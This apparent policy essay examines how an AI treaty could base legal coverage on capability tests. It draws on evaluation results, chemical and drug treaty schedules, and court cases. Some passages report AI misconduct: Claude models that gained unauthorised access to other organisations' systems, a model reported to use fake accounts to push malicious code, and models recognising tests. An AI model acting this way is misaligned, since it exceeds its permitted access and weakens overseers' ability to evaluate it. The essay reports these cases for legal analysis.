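Chandra and colleagues at first thought that GPT-6 Astra had got several more problems wrong. When they consulted the experts who had set the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Once the experts had corrected these, the model's answer was right in every case. After the final runs, the researchers also discovered that two questions had not fully specified which conventions to use, so they accepted those used in the answers. This is sensible in research, but an authority that changed its marking scheme after seeing a model's answers would have to explain to a court why the change was fair.

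SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, was long a standard measure of coding ability. Epoch AI (September 2026), in *SWE-bench Verified*, reports that OpenAI declared in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the automatic checks rejected correct solutions. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found faulty checks in at least 59% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the whole set. A model that solved all 500 correctly could therefore have scored as low as 84% and fallen below an 85% threshold. Having seen problems in training raises a model's score, so the benchmark can understate one model's ability and overstate another's.

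Appeals will not correct all such mistakes. A developer that wants to avoid being covered by the law will appeal marking errors that raise its score, but has no reason to report a correct answer that the checker rejected. The authority would have to look for those errors itself. A good place to start is the strongest models' answers that were marked wrong, where the physicists found such errors.

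### A break-in that started inside the network

On 1 December 2026, AISI published the results of its hardest hacking test so far, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network had stronger security than its earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. The testers switched off the safeguards that normally limit a model's help with hacking. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

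The two Astra models' results were almost perfectly repeatable, but the testers had set up the network incorrectly, which gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the models still had no login details but effectively began as if an attacker already had a foothold. Repeating a test reduces the effect of chance but doesn't correct a mistake present in every run, so the 23 successes cannot show how the models would have done from the intended starting point.

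Whether a coverage determination based on this test should stand depends on the wording of the law. If the treaty covered models that can break into a hardened network from outside, the determination should fail, because nobody tested that. The Astra models might well have managed it, but the authority would be guessing. If it covered models that can take over such a network from an existing foothold, the error would matter much less, though the authority would still have to show that the accidental access was no greater than the foothold described in the test protocol.

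General descriptions of capability are the easiest to dispute. OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking depends partly on whether a model can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a broad goal. AISI considers that its results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models at this level. If a treaty used the same words, a developer could dispute the determination by arguing that an attack which begins inside the network is not end-to-end. The authority could answer that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same network, so the extra access alone was not enough to gain control. That is a good argument that the test was not trivial, but it does not prove that the Astra models could have got in without help.

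An authority could reasonably use such a result to delay a release for a few weeks while it repeated the test. A fine would be much harder to defend, and a criminal court should acquit if the offence depended on an attack from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the network, which would resolve most of this dispute.

Two smaller details would also matter in court. An infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. AISI reasonably left that run out of the success rate, but a legal protocol should specify beforehand when testers may discard a run. AISI also tested an early copy of GPT-6.2 Astra and, Constantin reports, finished on 13 November, a few days before OpenAI launched the model. The authority would need evidence that, apart from its safeguards, the model on sale was the one AISI had tested.

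Set-up errors can stay hidden for a long time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which a Claude model was told during an evaluation partner's tests that it had no internet access, although a misconfiguration had connected it. The models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching roughly 141,000 records of test runs. The search missed some records, and the fourth case, from January 2026, was discovered only in August. By then the EU courts' usual two-month limit for challenging a January decision would have passed. An AI law should therefore let the authority or the developer reopen a determination if either later discovers that the test was not set up as described.

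### Failing a test proves less than passing it

Completing an attack under the right conditions shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails may only have needed better prompts or more time. AISI accepts that this could be true of GPT-5.6 Sol. Decisions that a model is covered are therefore likely to be more reliable than decisions that it is not.

Results are harder to reproduce for very capable models, because testers run out of difficult tasks. In June 2026 METR (2026), a US organisation that evaluates AI models, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. It could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, and said it would need more hard tasks to do so by testing alone. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, though it relied partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. For a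 later version, Claude Mythos 5.1, METR based its assessment mainly on such background information and on material from Anthropic, including the company's own scores on 212 benchmarks. METR also ran a few tests of its own over ten working days. Its assessment is a useful second opinion, but it did not independently reproduce the 212 results.

Tests of what a model is inclined to do are further from satisfying a court than tests of what it can do. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning a tendency to pursue aims their developers did not intend. The three METR researchers thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called Anthropic's report "far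 from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was relatively brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

With evidence this inconclusive, the outcome of a case would depend almost entirely on which side had the burden of proof. The law would probably cover all the most advanced models if developers had to rule out misalignment, but it might cover none of them if the authority had to prove it.

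More access may not settle such questions. METR saw extensive confidential data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerned the risk that models could take over AI research itself. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July. But it thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then, and that is too uncertain a finding for a legal threshold. Much of the redacted evidence in a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), had "multiple plausible interpretations", and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Anthropic had also redacted most of what METR found most informative, so an outsider could not repeat the analysis.

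Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that discussion of auditing AI companies has advanced faster than the science, because there are "no settled methods" for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control. This is a strong reason for treaty drafters to base coverage on models' skills and to address misalignment through duties that apply once a model is covered.

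### Measuring the effect on people

A treaty could also cover a model because of what people achieve with its help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, while the others had only the internet. About 5.2% of the AI group completed a core set of biology tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

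The trial leaves open whether the models helped. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers combined the results, they estimated that AI help multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models might therefore have reduced success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. If a treaty covered models that raised novices' success by half, this trial could not have shown whether the treaty applied to these models.

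A trigger based on a trial with novices comes much closer to the harm that drafters worry about than a quiz score does, because knowing the answer to a question is different from carrying out the work. But such trials are slow and expensive. The 2025 trial ran that summer and was published the following February, and drafters cannot assume that its result holds for the stronger models released since. Repeating it would also require new participants, and differences in their skill and patience would add variation to the results. Trials are therefore better suited to setting a threshold than to deciding each model's status. If several trials found that only models above a certain score on a cheap test gave novices real help, the treaty could use that score as its threshold.

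### What a written test protocol could fix

Many of these differences arise because nobody has specified the conditions, so better drafting would remove or reduce them.

| Source of variation | What the protocol should specify | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | How many runs, and how many must succeed | Some chance variation |
| Computing budget | A limit on tokens and time for each run | Abilities that appear only with more spending |
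| Tools | The exact software, and whether the web is available | Changes in the web itself |
| Model version | A digital fingerprint of the tested file | Later modifications by other people |
| Marking | A fixed answer key and a procedure for correcting it | Errors that nobody notices |
| Starting access | A check of the set-up before each run, with a record | Mistakes that the check misses |

The entry on tools should include the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work. Chandra and colleagues ran GLM through Anthropic's harness and DeepSeek through OpenAI's, and thought other combinations might do better. A developer could fairly complain if the authority changed the harness between two tests and treated the results as comparable.

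A protocol cannot guarantee that a model has not seen the tasks in training. Models also increasingly show signs of recognising tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because they recognised the tests or because of better training. More precise instructions would not settle that disagreement.

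Drafters have to decide how much freedom testers get in eliciting a model's capabilities. Fixed prompts should produce similar scores across laboratories, but a skilled attacker may get more out of the model than the test did. Letting testers try whatever works will probably get closer to the model's real limit, but the score will depend on who they are. A treaty could use fixed prompts to decide whether it covers a model, because developers have to anticipate that result and courts have to check it. It could then use open-ended testing to decide how strict the security review should be.

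## How treaty decisions become enforceable in national law

Even a complete test protocol does not bind a developer until national law adopts it. If the treaty body later replaces the protocol, national law has to adopt the new one, and two versions of the test may exist for a while. No AI treaty has gone through this yet, but the treaties on chemical weapons and psychotropic drugs have, because both require criminal penalties and rely on technical lists that an international body can change without a new treaty.

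### The duty to punish individuals

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997 and has 193 member states. Article VII requires each state to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids the state to do, and to enact penal laws that enforce the prohibition. These laws must also apply to the state's citizens abroad. Each state adopts these measures "in accordance with its constitutional processes", so the statutes that implement this shared duty differ from state to state.

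The Convention defines a chemical weapon mainly by purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as one unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or research, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. This definition also covers chemicals that aren't listed in the Convention's annex. The annex groups particular chemicals into three schedules, which determine what companies must declare and what inspectors may check. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no use except as weapons.

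The latest count of states with laws implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention is in *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), by the treaty's agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). By 31 July 2025, 166 states had reported some implementing legislation. Laws in 130 states (67% of all members), up from 107 in 2013, covered every basic measure the agency expects, including definitions, prohibitions, penalties and controls on transfers. The other 36 of the 166 had gaps in their laws, and a further 27 members had adopted none or had not reported any.

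After 28 years, a third of the members still had no complete set of laws on record. The states reported these figures themselves, and some told the agency that they had no full overview of their own legislation. The figures cover only laws, not prosecutions. The 67% is less discouraging than it looks, because an AI treaty could work at first if the few countries with leading developers legislated well. But a developer that wanted to avoid the rules could then move to one of the many countries without complete laws.

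### The first change to the chemical schedules

Most amendments to the Chemical Weapons Convention need a special conference and then ratification by states. Article XV provides a shorter process for technical or administrative changes to the annexes. The OPCW's Director-General evaluates a state's proposal, and the Executive Council recommends whether to adopt it. If the Council favours the change and no state objects within 90 days, it passes. If a state objects, the full conference of members decides. An approved change normally takes effect for every state, without ratification, 180 days after the Director-General announces the approval.

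Member states first used this route to change the schedules in 2019, the year after someone poisoned the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal in England with a novichok nerve agent. The Arms Control Association's *Updating the CWC* describes the negotiations as difficult. On 27 November 2019 the conference added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to Schedule 1, and the change took effect internationally on 7 June 2020.

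The new entries did not take effect in every country's law on the treaty date. The OPCW told its members that each had to review its own legislation to work out how to apply them (OPCW, 2020). Five years after the treaty date, only 82 states (43%) had given effect to the additions, including those where this happened automatically. Another 12 were working on it, and 99 had either not done so or not told the agency. In the group of western European and similar states, 21 of 29 had given effect to the additions, compared with 13 of 52 in Africa.

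Drafting is part of the explanation. The OPCW found that national laws bring in the schedules in at least four ways. Some states copy them into a statute, a regulation or a national control list, while others refer directly to the treaty's annex. A copied list is a static reference, which adopts one fixed version of another text, so someone has to update it by hand. A direct reference can be dynamic, which means it adopts the other text as amended from time to time.

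The United States copies the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules into its regulations. The new entries appeared there on 7 January 2021, seven months after they took effect under the treaty, according to the Federal Register's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations and the Export Administration Regulations* (2021). Industry opposition did not cause the delay, as the Commerce Department had asked companies in August 2019 whether the proposed additions would harm them and had received no comments. Numerical limits must also be written into the regulations. Companies followed a higher US concentration threshold for declaring mixtures containing certain Schedule 2 chemicals until the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the part of the department responsible for these rules, lowered it to follow the treaty's guidelines more closely.

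Canada had copied the Chemical Weapons Convention's original schedules into its implementing statute. In a December 2023 debate, the parliamentary secretary Rob Oliphant said that the copy had been out of date since 2020 (openparliament.ca, *An Act to amend the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act*). Under the statute, the Convention still prevailed if the two texts disagreed. In June 2024, the Parliament of Canada's *An Act to amend the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act* (2024) repealed the copy and redefined the Convention as the treaty "as amended from time to time pursuant to Article XV".

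Suppose a Canadian laboratory had kept a novichok sample for harmless research in 2022 without the permission that Schedule 1 chemicals require. The statute's list omitted the substance, but the treaty's list included it, and the statute gave priority to the treaty. A prosecutor could have relied on the treaty's list, but the laboratory could have answered that Parliament had printed the wrong one. It was also unclear when the additions to the treaty's list took effect. The OPCW gives the date as 7 June 2020 for all members, while the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2021) gives it as 5 February 2021 for Canada.

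These gaps did less harm than they might have, because using any toxic chemical to hurt people was already illegal. The novichok that poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in August 2020 differed enough from the one used on Skripal to fall outside even the amended schedules, Oliphant told the House, but using it still breached the Convention. Test-based coverage has no such fallback, so if a developer's duty depends entirely on a test, the duty does not apply when the test is outdated. Drafters could reduce the risk by adding a separate offence of knowingly supplying a model for a serious attack, whatever the model's score.

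### A chemical weapons case about a burned thumb

General offences can also go wrong, as the US Supreme Court's *Bond v. United States* (2014) shows. Bond, a microbiologist, learned that her husband had fathered her friend's unborn child. She took an arsenic compound from her employer, bought another toxic chemical online, and over several months spread them on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob. The friend noticed the powder almost every time and suffered only a minor thumb burn. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the 1998 statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, and she received six years in prison.

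The statute follows the treaty closely. It forbids using any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm, unless the purpose is peaceful. Read literally, this covered what Bond did, but six of the nine justices held that the statute did not apply. States traditionally punish local assaults, and the majority would not assume that Congress had meant to take over that role unless the text clearly indicated it. The other three justices thought the wording plainly covered Bond but that Congress had no power to legislate that broadly.

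The majority avoided deciding how far Congress can legislate to carry out a treaty. Under *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), Congress can implement a treaty through laws it could not otherwise pass, and *Bond* left that precedent standing. The question may not matter much for AI, because Congress can regulate commercial models through its ordinary power over interstate commerce.

*Bond* matters more for how drafters write the offence. A statute that copied a treaty's ban on "misusing an AI system capable of causing serious harm" might literally apply to a man who used a modified model to get into his former wife's email. An American court would probably look for a sign that Congress wanted a treaty offence to cover such conduct, and could narrow the clause in a way no developer could have predicted. An offence of releasing, without a security review, a model that solves 120 of 200 specified tasks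 carries less of this risk, because local police have never handled such conduct and the threshold indicates what Congress intended to cover.

### From a scientific review to a drug offence

The schedules of the Convention on Psychotropic Substances, a UN treaty of 1971, change far more often. The process starts when a member state or the World Health Organization (WHO) notifies the UN Secretary-General that a substance may need international control. The WHO then reviews the evidence. It has to find, broadly, that the substance acts on the central nervous system and can cause dependence, or that its harmful effects resemble those of a substance already on the schedules. It also needs sufficient evidence that people are abusing the substance, or are likely to, on a scale that justifies international control.

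The WHO sends its findings and a recommendation to the UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs. The WHO's assessment is decisive on medical and scientific matters, but the Commission may also weigh economic, social, legal and administrative factors, so it can reject the recommendation. Adding a substance requires a two-thirds vote, or 36 of the Commission's 53 members.

MDMB-FUBINACA, a synthetic cannabinoid that the WHO associates with multiple poisonings, recently went through this process. The Commission placed it in Schedule II in March 2026, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime notice *Three NPS placed under international control* (2026).

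After the vote, the Secretary-General sends the decision to states, and it becomes fully effective 180 days later. During those 180 days a state may declare that exceptional circumstances prevent it from applying all the controls, though it must still apply a minimum set. It may also ask the UN's Economic and Social Council to review the decision. The Council can confirm, alter or revoke the decision, which remains in effect during the review. A manufacturer cannot request a review, so a company that disagrees with the science has to persuade a government to request one.

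Even after 180 days, the treaty itself does not make selling the powder a crime. Article 22 requires each state to punish intentional breaches of the national laws it has adopted under the treaty, with prison for serious ones. Selling the powder therefore becomes an offence when national law covers the substance. The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) added MDMB-FUBINACA to the national schedules by temporary order in April 2017, nine years before the international vote. In a country that had never listed it, selling it might still be legal after the international deadline, and the state would be in breach of the treaty.

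American law also requires the health department to publish any change the UN proposes under the 1971 treaty and invite comments before the vote. The department's recommendation then binds the American delegate. If the Commission adds a substance and the normal domestic procedure would miss the 180-day deadline, the Attorney General must issue a temporary order that meets the treaty's minimum requirements. An AI statute could copy this arrangement fairly easily, which would give companies a chance to object at home to a proposed test before an international body adopts it.

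The drug treaty also lists substances by name, so a seller can check whether one is covered without repeating the WHO's pharmacology. If an international body tested AI models and listed those over the threshold by name, their developers would have very clear notice. But the 180 days come on top of the review and the vote, and a developer might have replaced the model by the time that period ends.

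### How China adopts international lists

China publishes its own lists. Under its 1995 regulations on controlled chemicals, the responsible ministry proposes the list and the State Council, the country's cabinet, approves it, according to CIRS's *What is the background for the revision* (2024). After the 2019 vote at the OPCW, the ministry published a draft in January 2020 and held a second consultation in March. ChemLinked's *China Consults on the Revision to the List of Monitored Chemicals* (2020) reports that the second consultation made only slight changes. The final list was published on 3 June 2020, according to CIRS's *List of Various Chemicals Subject to Supervision and Control* (2024). It took effect that day, four days before the treaty deadline and seven months before the United States acted.

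Drug offences work in a similar way. China's Criminal Law names a few drugs, such as heroin and methamphetamine, and then adds other narcotic and psychotropic substances that the state controls by regulation. Officials can therefore widen the offence by adding to a catalogue, without changing the code. The 2025 catalogue of drugs without medical use has 396 individual entries and three whole classes (Ministry of Public Security of China, *三部门联合发布最新版《非药用类麻醉药品和精神药品目录》*). One class is synthetic cannabinoids, so MDMB-FUBINACA was probably illegal in China before the international vote too.

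The catalogue took effect on the day it was published, though most of it reorganised existing lists. On 17 June 2026, three Chinese authorities gave sellers two weeks' notice that they would control 16 more substances from 1 July (Yang, 2026, *China to regulate 16 new substances starting July 1*).

If China joined an AI treaty with a technical test, a ministry would most likely publish the test as a national standard or list, and Chinese courts would apply that text. This would be clear enough to satisfy *lex certa*, since a developer would have one official Chinese document to consult. The process could also be very quick. But nothing in these examples guarantees a minimum notice period. Two weeks may be enough to stop selling a powder, but a developer might need longer to run a new set of hacking tests and repeat the doubtful results.

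### What American law allows an agency to add to a crime

Many constitutions limit how far a legislature can let another body complete the definition of a crime. *Touby v. United States* (1991) is the leading American case on a technical list. In the 1980s, makers of illegal drugs kept altering molecules faster than the government could add them to the list of controlled substances, which took six to twelve months under the full procedure. Congress therefore let the Attorney General list a substance temporarily, at the time for up to 18 months, when necessary to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety". The Attorney General delegated this power to the Drug Enforcement Administration, which used it to list a stimulant called Euphoria. A jury then convicted Daniel and Lyrissa Touby of making it.

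The Toubys argued that Congress had given a prosecutor its power to define crimes. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may give an agency power to make rules only if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide it. The Supreme Court did not decide whether criminal rules need more specific guidance, because it thought this statute would pass either way. The statute required the Attorney General to consider the pattern of abuse, its scope and the risk to public health, publish 30 days' notice, and consider any comments from the health department. It also barred direct appeals against a temporary order, but the Court agreed that a defendant could still challenge the order at trial.

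An American statute could probably let an agency add tests or change thresholds on terms like those the Supreme Court upheld in *Touby*. The statute would need to state the danger the agency must find and the factors it must consider, and require notice. It should also let a prosecuted developer challenge the test itself in its defense. *Touby* supports this only for an American agency answerable to the President.

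A treaty body's decisions are harder to make enforceable, and the main obstacle in US law is *NRDC v. EPA* (2006). The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, required rich countries to stop making the pesticide methyl bromide by 2005, except for uses that the parties agreed were critical. In 2004 the parties approved amounts for the United States and decided that countries should take account of existing stocks before allowing new production. The EPA allowed new production while companies still held large stocks, and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued, arguing that this broke the parties' decisions. It had a good textual argument, because the Clean Air Act permits such exemptions only so far as they are consistent with the Protocol.

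The D.C. Circuit rejected the claim. It reasoned that if the parties' later decisions were law in American courts, then either Congress had delegated lawmaking to an international body or the parties could amend a treaty without the Senate. Both possibilities raised serious constitutional problems, so the court read the statute to avoid them. It treated the decisions as political commitments for governments to settle among themselves.

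There is a respectable argument that Congress could adopt such decisions in advance, and the court did not hold otherwise. In *United States v. Sharpnack* (1958), the Supreme Court upheld a federal law that applies the surrounding state's criminal law on military bases and other federal land, including offences the state creates later. The Court reasoned that Congress was continuously adopting state law, not delegating its power to the states. A prosecutor could describe a dynamic reference to a treaty test the same way. But state legislatures are part of the American constitutional system and answer to American voters, unlike an assembly of foreign governments. A criminal conviction based on an automatically updated treaty test would be a poor case in which to try the argument.

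Recent rulings leave these rules mostly intact but make careful drafting more important. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that courts may no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute merely because it is reasonable, so an agency that stretched "advanced capability" to cover a new test could not expect a court to accept its view. The Court added that Congress may still expressly give an agency discretion, for example to define a term, and judges then check only that the agency has reasoned properly and stayed within its limits. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court declined to tighten the nondelegation doctrine and upheld a telephone subsidy fund by six votes to three. A private company calculated the fund's needs, which the majority accepted because the Federal Communications Commission kept the final decision. The same year,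 in *United States v. Pheasant*, the Ninth Circuit upheld a law that makes it a crime to break the government's regulations on public land. An American agency could therefore very likely adopt a test written by international experts if it reviewed the test and made the decision itself.

### Two German cases on meat and food

Germany's constitution allows punishment only for acts that a law had already made criminal, and the legislature itself must make the essential decisions about which acts are punishable by prison. German lawyers use the term "blank criminal law" for a statute that sets a penalty but relies on another text to define the forbidden conduct. Such laws are common because many technical rules come from the EU.

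In September 2016, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a criminal statute on beef labelling after a Berlin court asked whether it was constitutional. The statute threatened up to a year in prison for breaking EU labelling rules, but only for breaches that a ministerial regulation specified as punishable. The main problem was that parliament had set the penalty but let the ministry choose the crimes, with no guidance in the statute beyond the need to enforce EU law. The EU rules were detailed, so whether butchers could understand them was a lesser concern.

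In March 2020 the same court upheld a similar provision in Germany's food code, which also punished breaches of EU rules listed in a ministerial regulation. But an EU rule qualified only if its content corresponded to requirements described in the code itself. Parliament had therefore already decided what kind of conduct was criminal, and the ministry only identified the matching EU provisions. The court accepted this even though a reader had to follow a long chain of references.

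A German AI statute would resemble the beef law, and probably fail, if it punished "breaches of the treaty's rules on covered models, as specified by the ministry". It would be closer to the food code if it punished releasing a model without a security review when the model "can carry out a complete attack on a protected computer network, as measured by the test in the regulation", because Parliament would have described the danger and the forbidden act and left the measurement to the regulation. Dynamic references are allowed in principle, but judges examine them more strictly because Parliament cannot know what a later version will contain.

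Mismatched start dates can cause trouble even when a national law and the international rules it refers to are both clear. On 2 July 2016 Germany's insider-trading law began to refer to a new EU regulation, but the relevant parts of that regulation applied only from 3 July. German law gives a defendant the benefit of the mildest law in force between the act and the judgment. Defendants argued that insider trading had been legal for one day and that this excused their earlier trades. The Federal Court of Justice disagreed in January 2017, reasoning that the German statute had itself made the EU rules applicable on 2 July. The Constitutional Court let that ruling stand in 2018. A legislature that replaces a test should end the old one at the moment the new one begins.

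### The Strasbourg opinion on legislation by reference

The European Court of Human Rights addressed the same technique in an advisory opinion of May 2020. Armenia's Constitutional Court had asked for the opinion during the prosecution of former president Robert Kocharyan over a deadly crackdown on protesters in 2008. He was charged with overthrowing the constitutional order, an offence that the criminal code defined by referring to articles of the constitution.

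In an advisory opinion, the European Court of Human Rights said that legislation by reference, where a criminal provision refers to another text, does not in itself breach Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Read together, the two texts must let people foresee what would make them criminally liable, with legal advice if necessary. The best way to ensure this is to make the reference explicit and set out the elements of the offence in the criminal provision. The other text must not extend the scope of the crime. Advisory opinions do not bind national courts, but if a court ignored this one, its state would risk losing a later case in Strasbourg.

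The last condition is the difficult one when a test changes. Suppose the statute covers models that solve 60% of the tasks "under the treaty protocol", and the treaty body then allows three attempts at each task instead of one, which in the earlier example was enough to take a model over the threshold. The developer would argue that an outside body had extended the crime. The prosecutor could reply that the crime was still releasing a covered model without a review, and that only the measurement had changed. That reply is reasonable if the treaty body has only corrected an answer key or repaired software. It is much weaker if the change brings a new group of models under the law, and the legislature would be wise to approve such a change itself.

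### When the treaty body replaces the 200-task test

In a hypothetical example, a treaty body announces on 1 March that a new test will replace the 200 tasks, with the same 60% threshold. The change takes effect internationally after 180 days, on 28 August. A developer's model scores 54% on the old test and 66% on the new one, and the developer releases it in several countries on 15 September without a security review. The answers below are predictions based on the practice and cases described above, and assume that no national authority except China's has acted by the release date.

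| National system | Test that governs the release | When the new test begins to bind |
|---|---|---|
| United States, test copied into a regulation | Old | When the agency's own amendment takes effect |
| United States, statute that adopts treaty changes automatically | Uncertain, and probably the old test in a criminal case | Safely, only when Congress or an agency adopts it |
| Canada, statute that refers to the treaty "as amended from time to time" | New | Probably 28 August |
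| Netherlands, decision of the treaty body applied directly | New for administrative duties, if the decision is precise enough | After official publication, and not before 28 August |
| Germany, criminal statute that refers to the treaty as amended | New only if Parliament has defined the essentials of the offence | 28 August at the earliest |
| China, test in a national list | The version on the list | The date in the official announcement |

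The Dutch constitution treats published decisions of international institutions like treaties. A prosecutor would still need a Dutch statute that made the conduct a crime.

The same release could thus be lawful in the United States and an offence in Canada, and the United States would then be failing to enforce the current treaty standard. If the scores were reversed, with 66% on the old test and 54% on the new, the American developer would still need a review that the treaty no longer required. This would not usually put the United States in breach, since most treaties let states be stricter.

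Static reference gives developers a text they can find in their own country's law, and the legislature or agency has seen every version, but updates are delayed. Suppose a treaty body revised its test every six months, as Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend, announcing one version on 1 January and the next on 1 July, each effective after 180 days. The first would bind states around the end of June and the second around the end of December. If the United States copied each version into its law seven months after it took effect under the treaty, as it did with the nerve agents, the first would enter American law at the end of January, a month after the second had replaced it, and American developers would always be working to an outdated test.

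Dynamic reference removes the delay but requires developers to keep up with changes. Small companies that modify other people's models may not follow the treaty body's announcements as closely as large companies can. Under the reasoning in *Heinrich*, each new version would also have to be public. The law should also settle the date, to avoid a mismatch like the one in Canada. UN sanctions lists, which name people and companies that governments must act against, raise similar questions.

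The way national law refers to the treaty's test can vary with the penalty. An administrative duty to submit a model for review could follow the treaty automatically in countries whose constitutions allow it, because the authority can tell the developer about a new test before imposing a sanction. For criminal liability, it is much safer to adopt a fixed version of the test in national law, even if this causes some delay. A fixed version also helps courts determine which law applied on the day the model was released.

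A new test can also affect old cases. Suppose a developer released a model in May, when the old test applied, and came to trial in November, after the new test had replaced it. The model scores 66% on the old test and 54% on the new one. European human rights law gives defendants the benefit of a milder criminal law adopted after the act, and the developer would argue that the new test is such a law. The prosecutor would answer that the offence had stayed the same and the treaty body had only updated a measuring method. Courts could reasonably accept either argument. In the 2020 opinion, the Strasbourg judges advised comparing the old and new law as they apply to the facts of the case, not in the abstract, which would probably help this developer. The US Constitution gives defendants no right to a milder later law. A legislature can prevent some of the argument by stating whether a new test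 applies only to later releases, though in Europe that clause would have to be compatible with Article 7.

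## How companies and individuals have appealed against official classifications

A developer that thinks an authority tested the wrong version of its model, or marked the answers badly, may have to challenge the coverage determination in court. No court appears to have reviewed such a determination yet, but companies have sued over decisions that put their online services in a stricter legal class, and individuals have sued after the UN put them on a sanctions list. The platform cases are the better guide to how judges review a threshold, while the sanctions cases deal with decisions by an international body.

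### The EU's two lists of large platforms

Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Commission designates an online platform as "very large" if at least 45 million people in the EU, about a tenth of the population, use it in an average month. The platform must then assess the risks it poses to society, pay for an independent audit and share data with researchers, among other duties. Under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the Commission designates the most powerful digital companies as "gatekeepers" and restricts how they treat rivals and customers. A company can ask the EU's General Court to annul either designation, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

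The lists have started to include AI products. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, with extra duties from the end of December, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. The Commission based the designation on ChatGPT's number of users, not on the abilities of its models.

### Zalando and the undefined count

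Zalando, a German online fashion shop, sells its own goods and lets other sellers offer theirs on the same site. Only the part of the site used by other sellers counts as an online platform under the DSA. About 83.3 million people used the whole site each month, and Zalando could not tell which of them had seen the other sellers' offers. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, Zalando therefore multiplied the total by those sellers' share of sales, 37%, which gave 30.8 million. The Commission used the full 83.3 million.

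Zalando argued that the threshold breached the principle of legal certainty because the law gives no clear method for counting users. It complained on its website that some platforms had reported visitors and others logged-in customers.

In September 2025 the General Court rejected both Zalando's user count and its complaint. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2025), in *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal*, explains that some product pages looked identical whoever the seller was, and customers learned the seller's name only after choosing a size. Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen other sellers' offers, so the Commission was entitled to treat all of them as having seen them.

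The court held that legal certainty does not require a rule to remove all doubt about its meaning. Each provider has to choose a reliable method that suits its service and does not produce too low a figure. The DSA allows the Commission to adopt a binding method, but its failure to do so did not make the rule uncertain, according to A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025). Garot adds in *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)* that overestimates did not worry the judges much, because a designation depends only on whether the figure is above 45 million.

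An authority defending a loosely specified AI test would cite the Zalando judgment, but it offers less support than it appears to. Zalando knew how many people visited its site, and the total was nearly twice the threshold. A developer whose model solves about 60 tasks with one attempt each and 131 with three has no equivalent total to start from. The two results measure different things, so neither is an overestimate of the other.

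### The fee decisions a week later

On 10 September 2025 the same court annulled three fees that the Commission had charged for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Very large platforms pay for their own supervision, and the amount depends on their number of users. The Commission had devised a common method of counting users from outside companies' data and attached it to each fee decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reports the objection that the method was an essential part of the fee, so the Commission should have adopted it in a delegated act. The European Parliament and the member states' governments can block such an act, but not an annex to an individual decision.

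The judges found nothing wrong with the companies' obligation to pay. They therefore left the fees in place for up to 12 months after the judgments become final, to give the Commission time to adopt the method properly. The Commission has appealed, so the 12 months have not begun.

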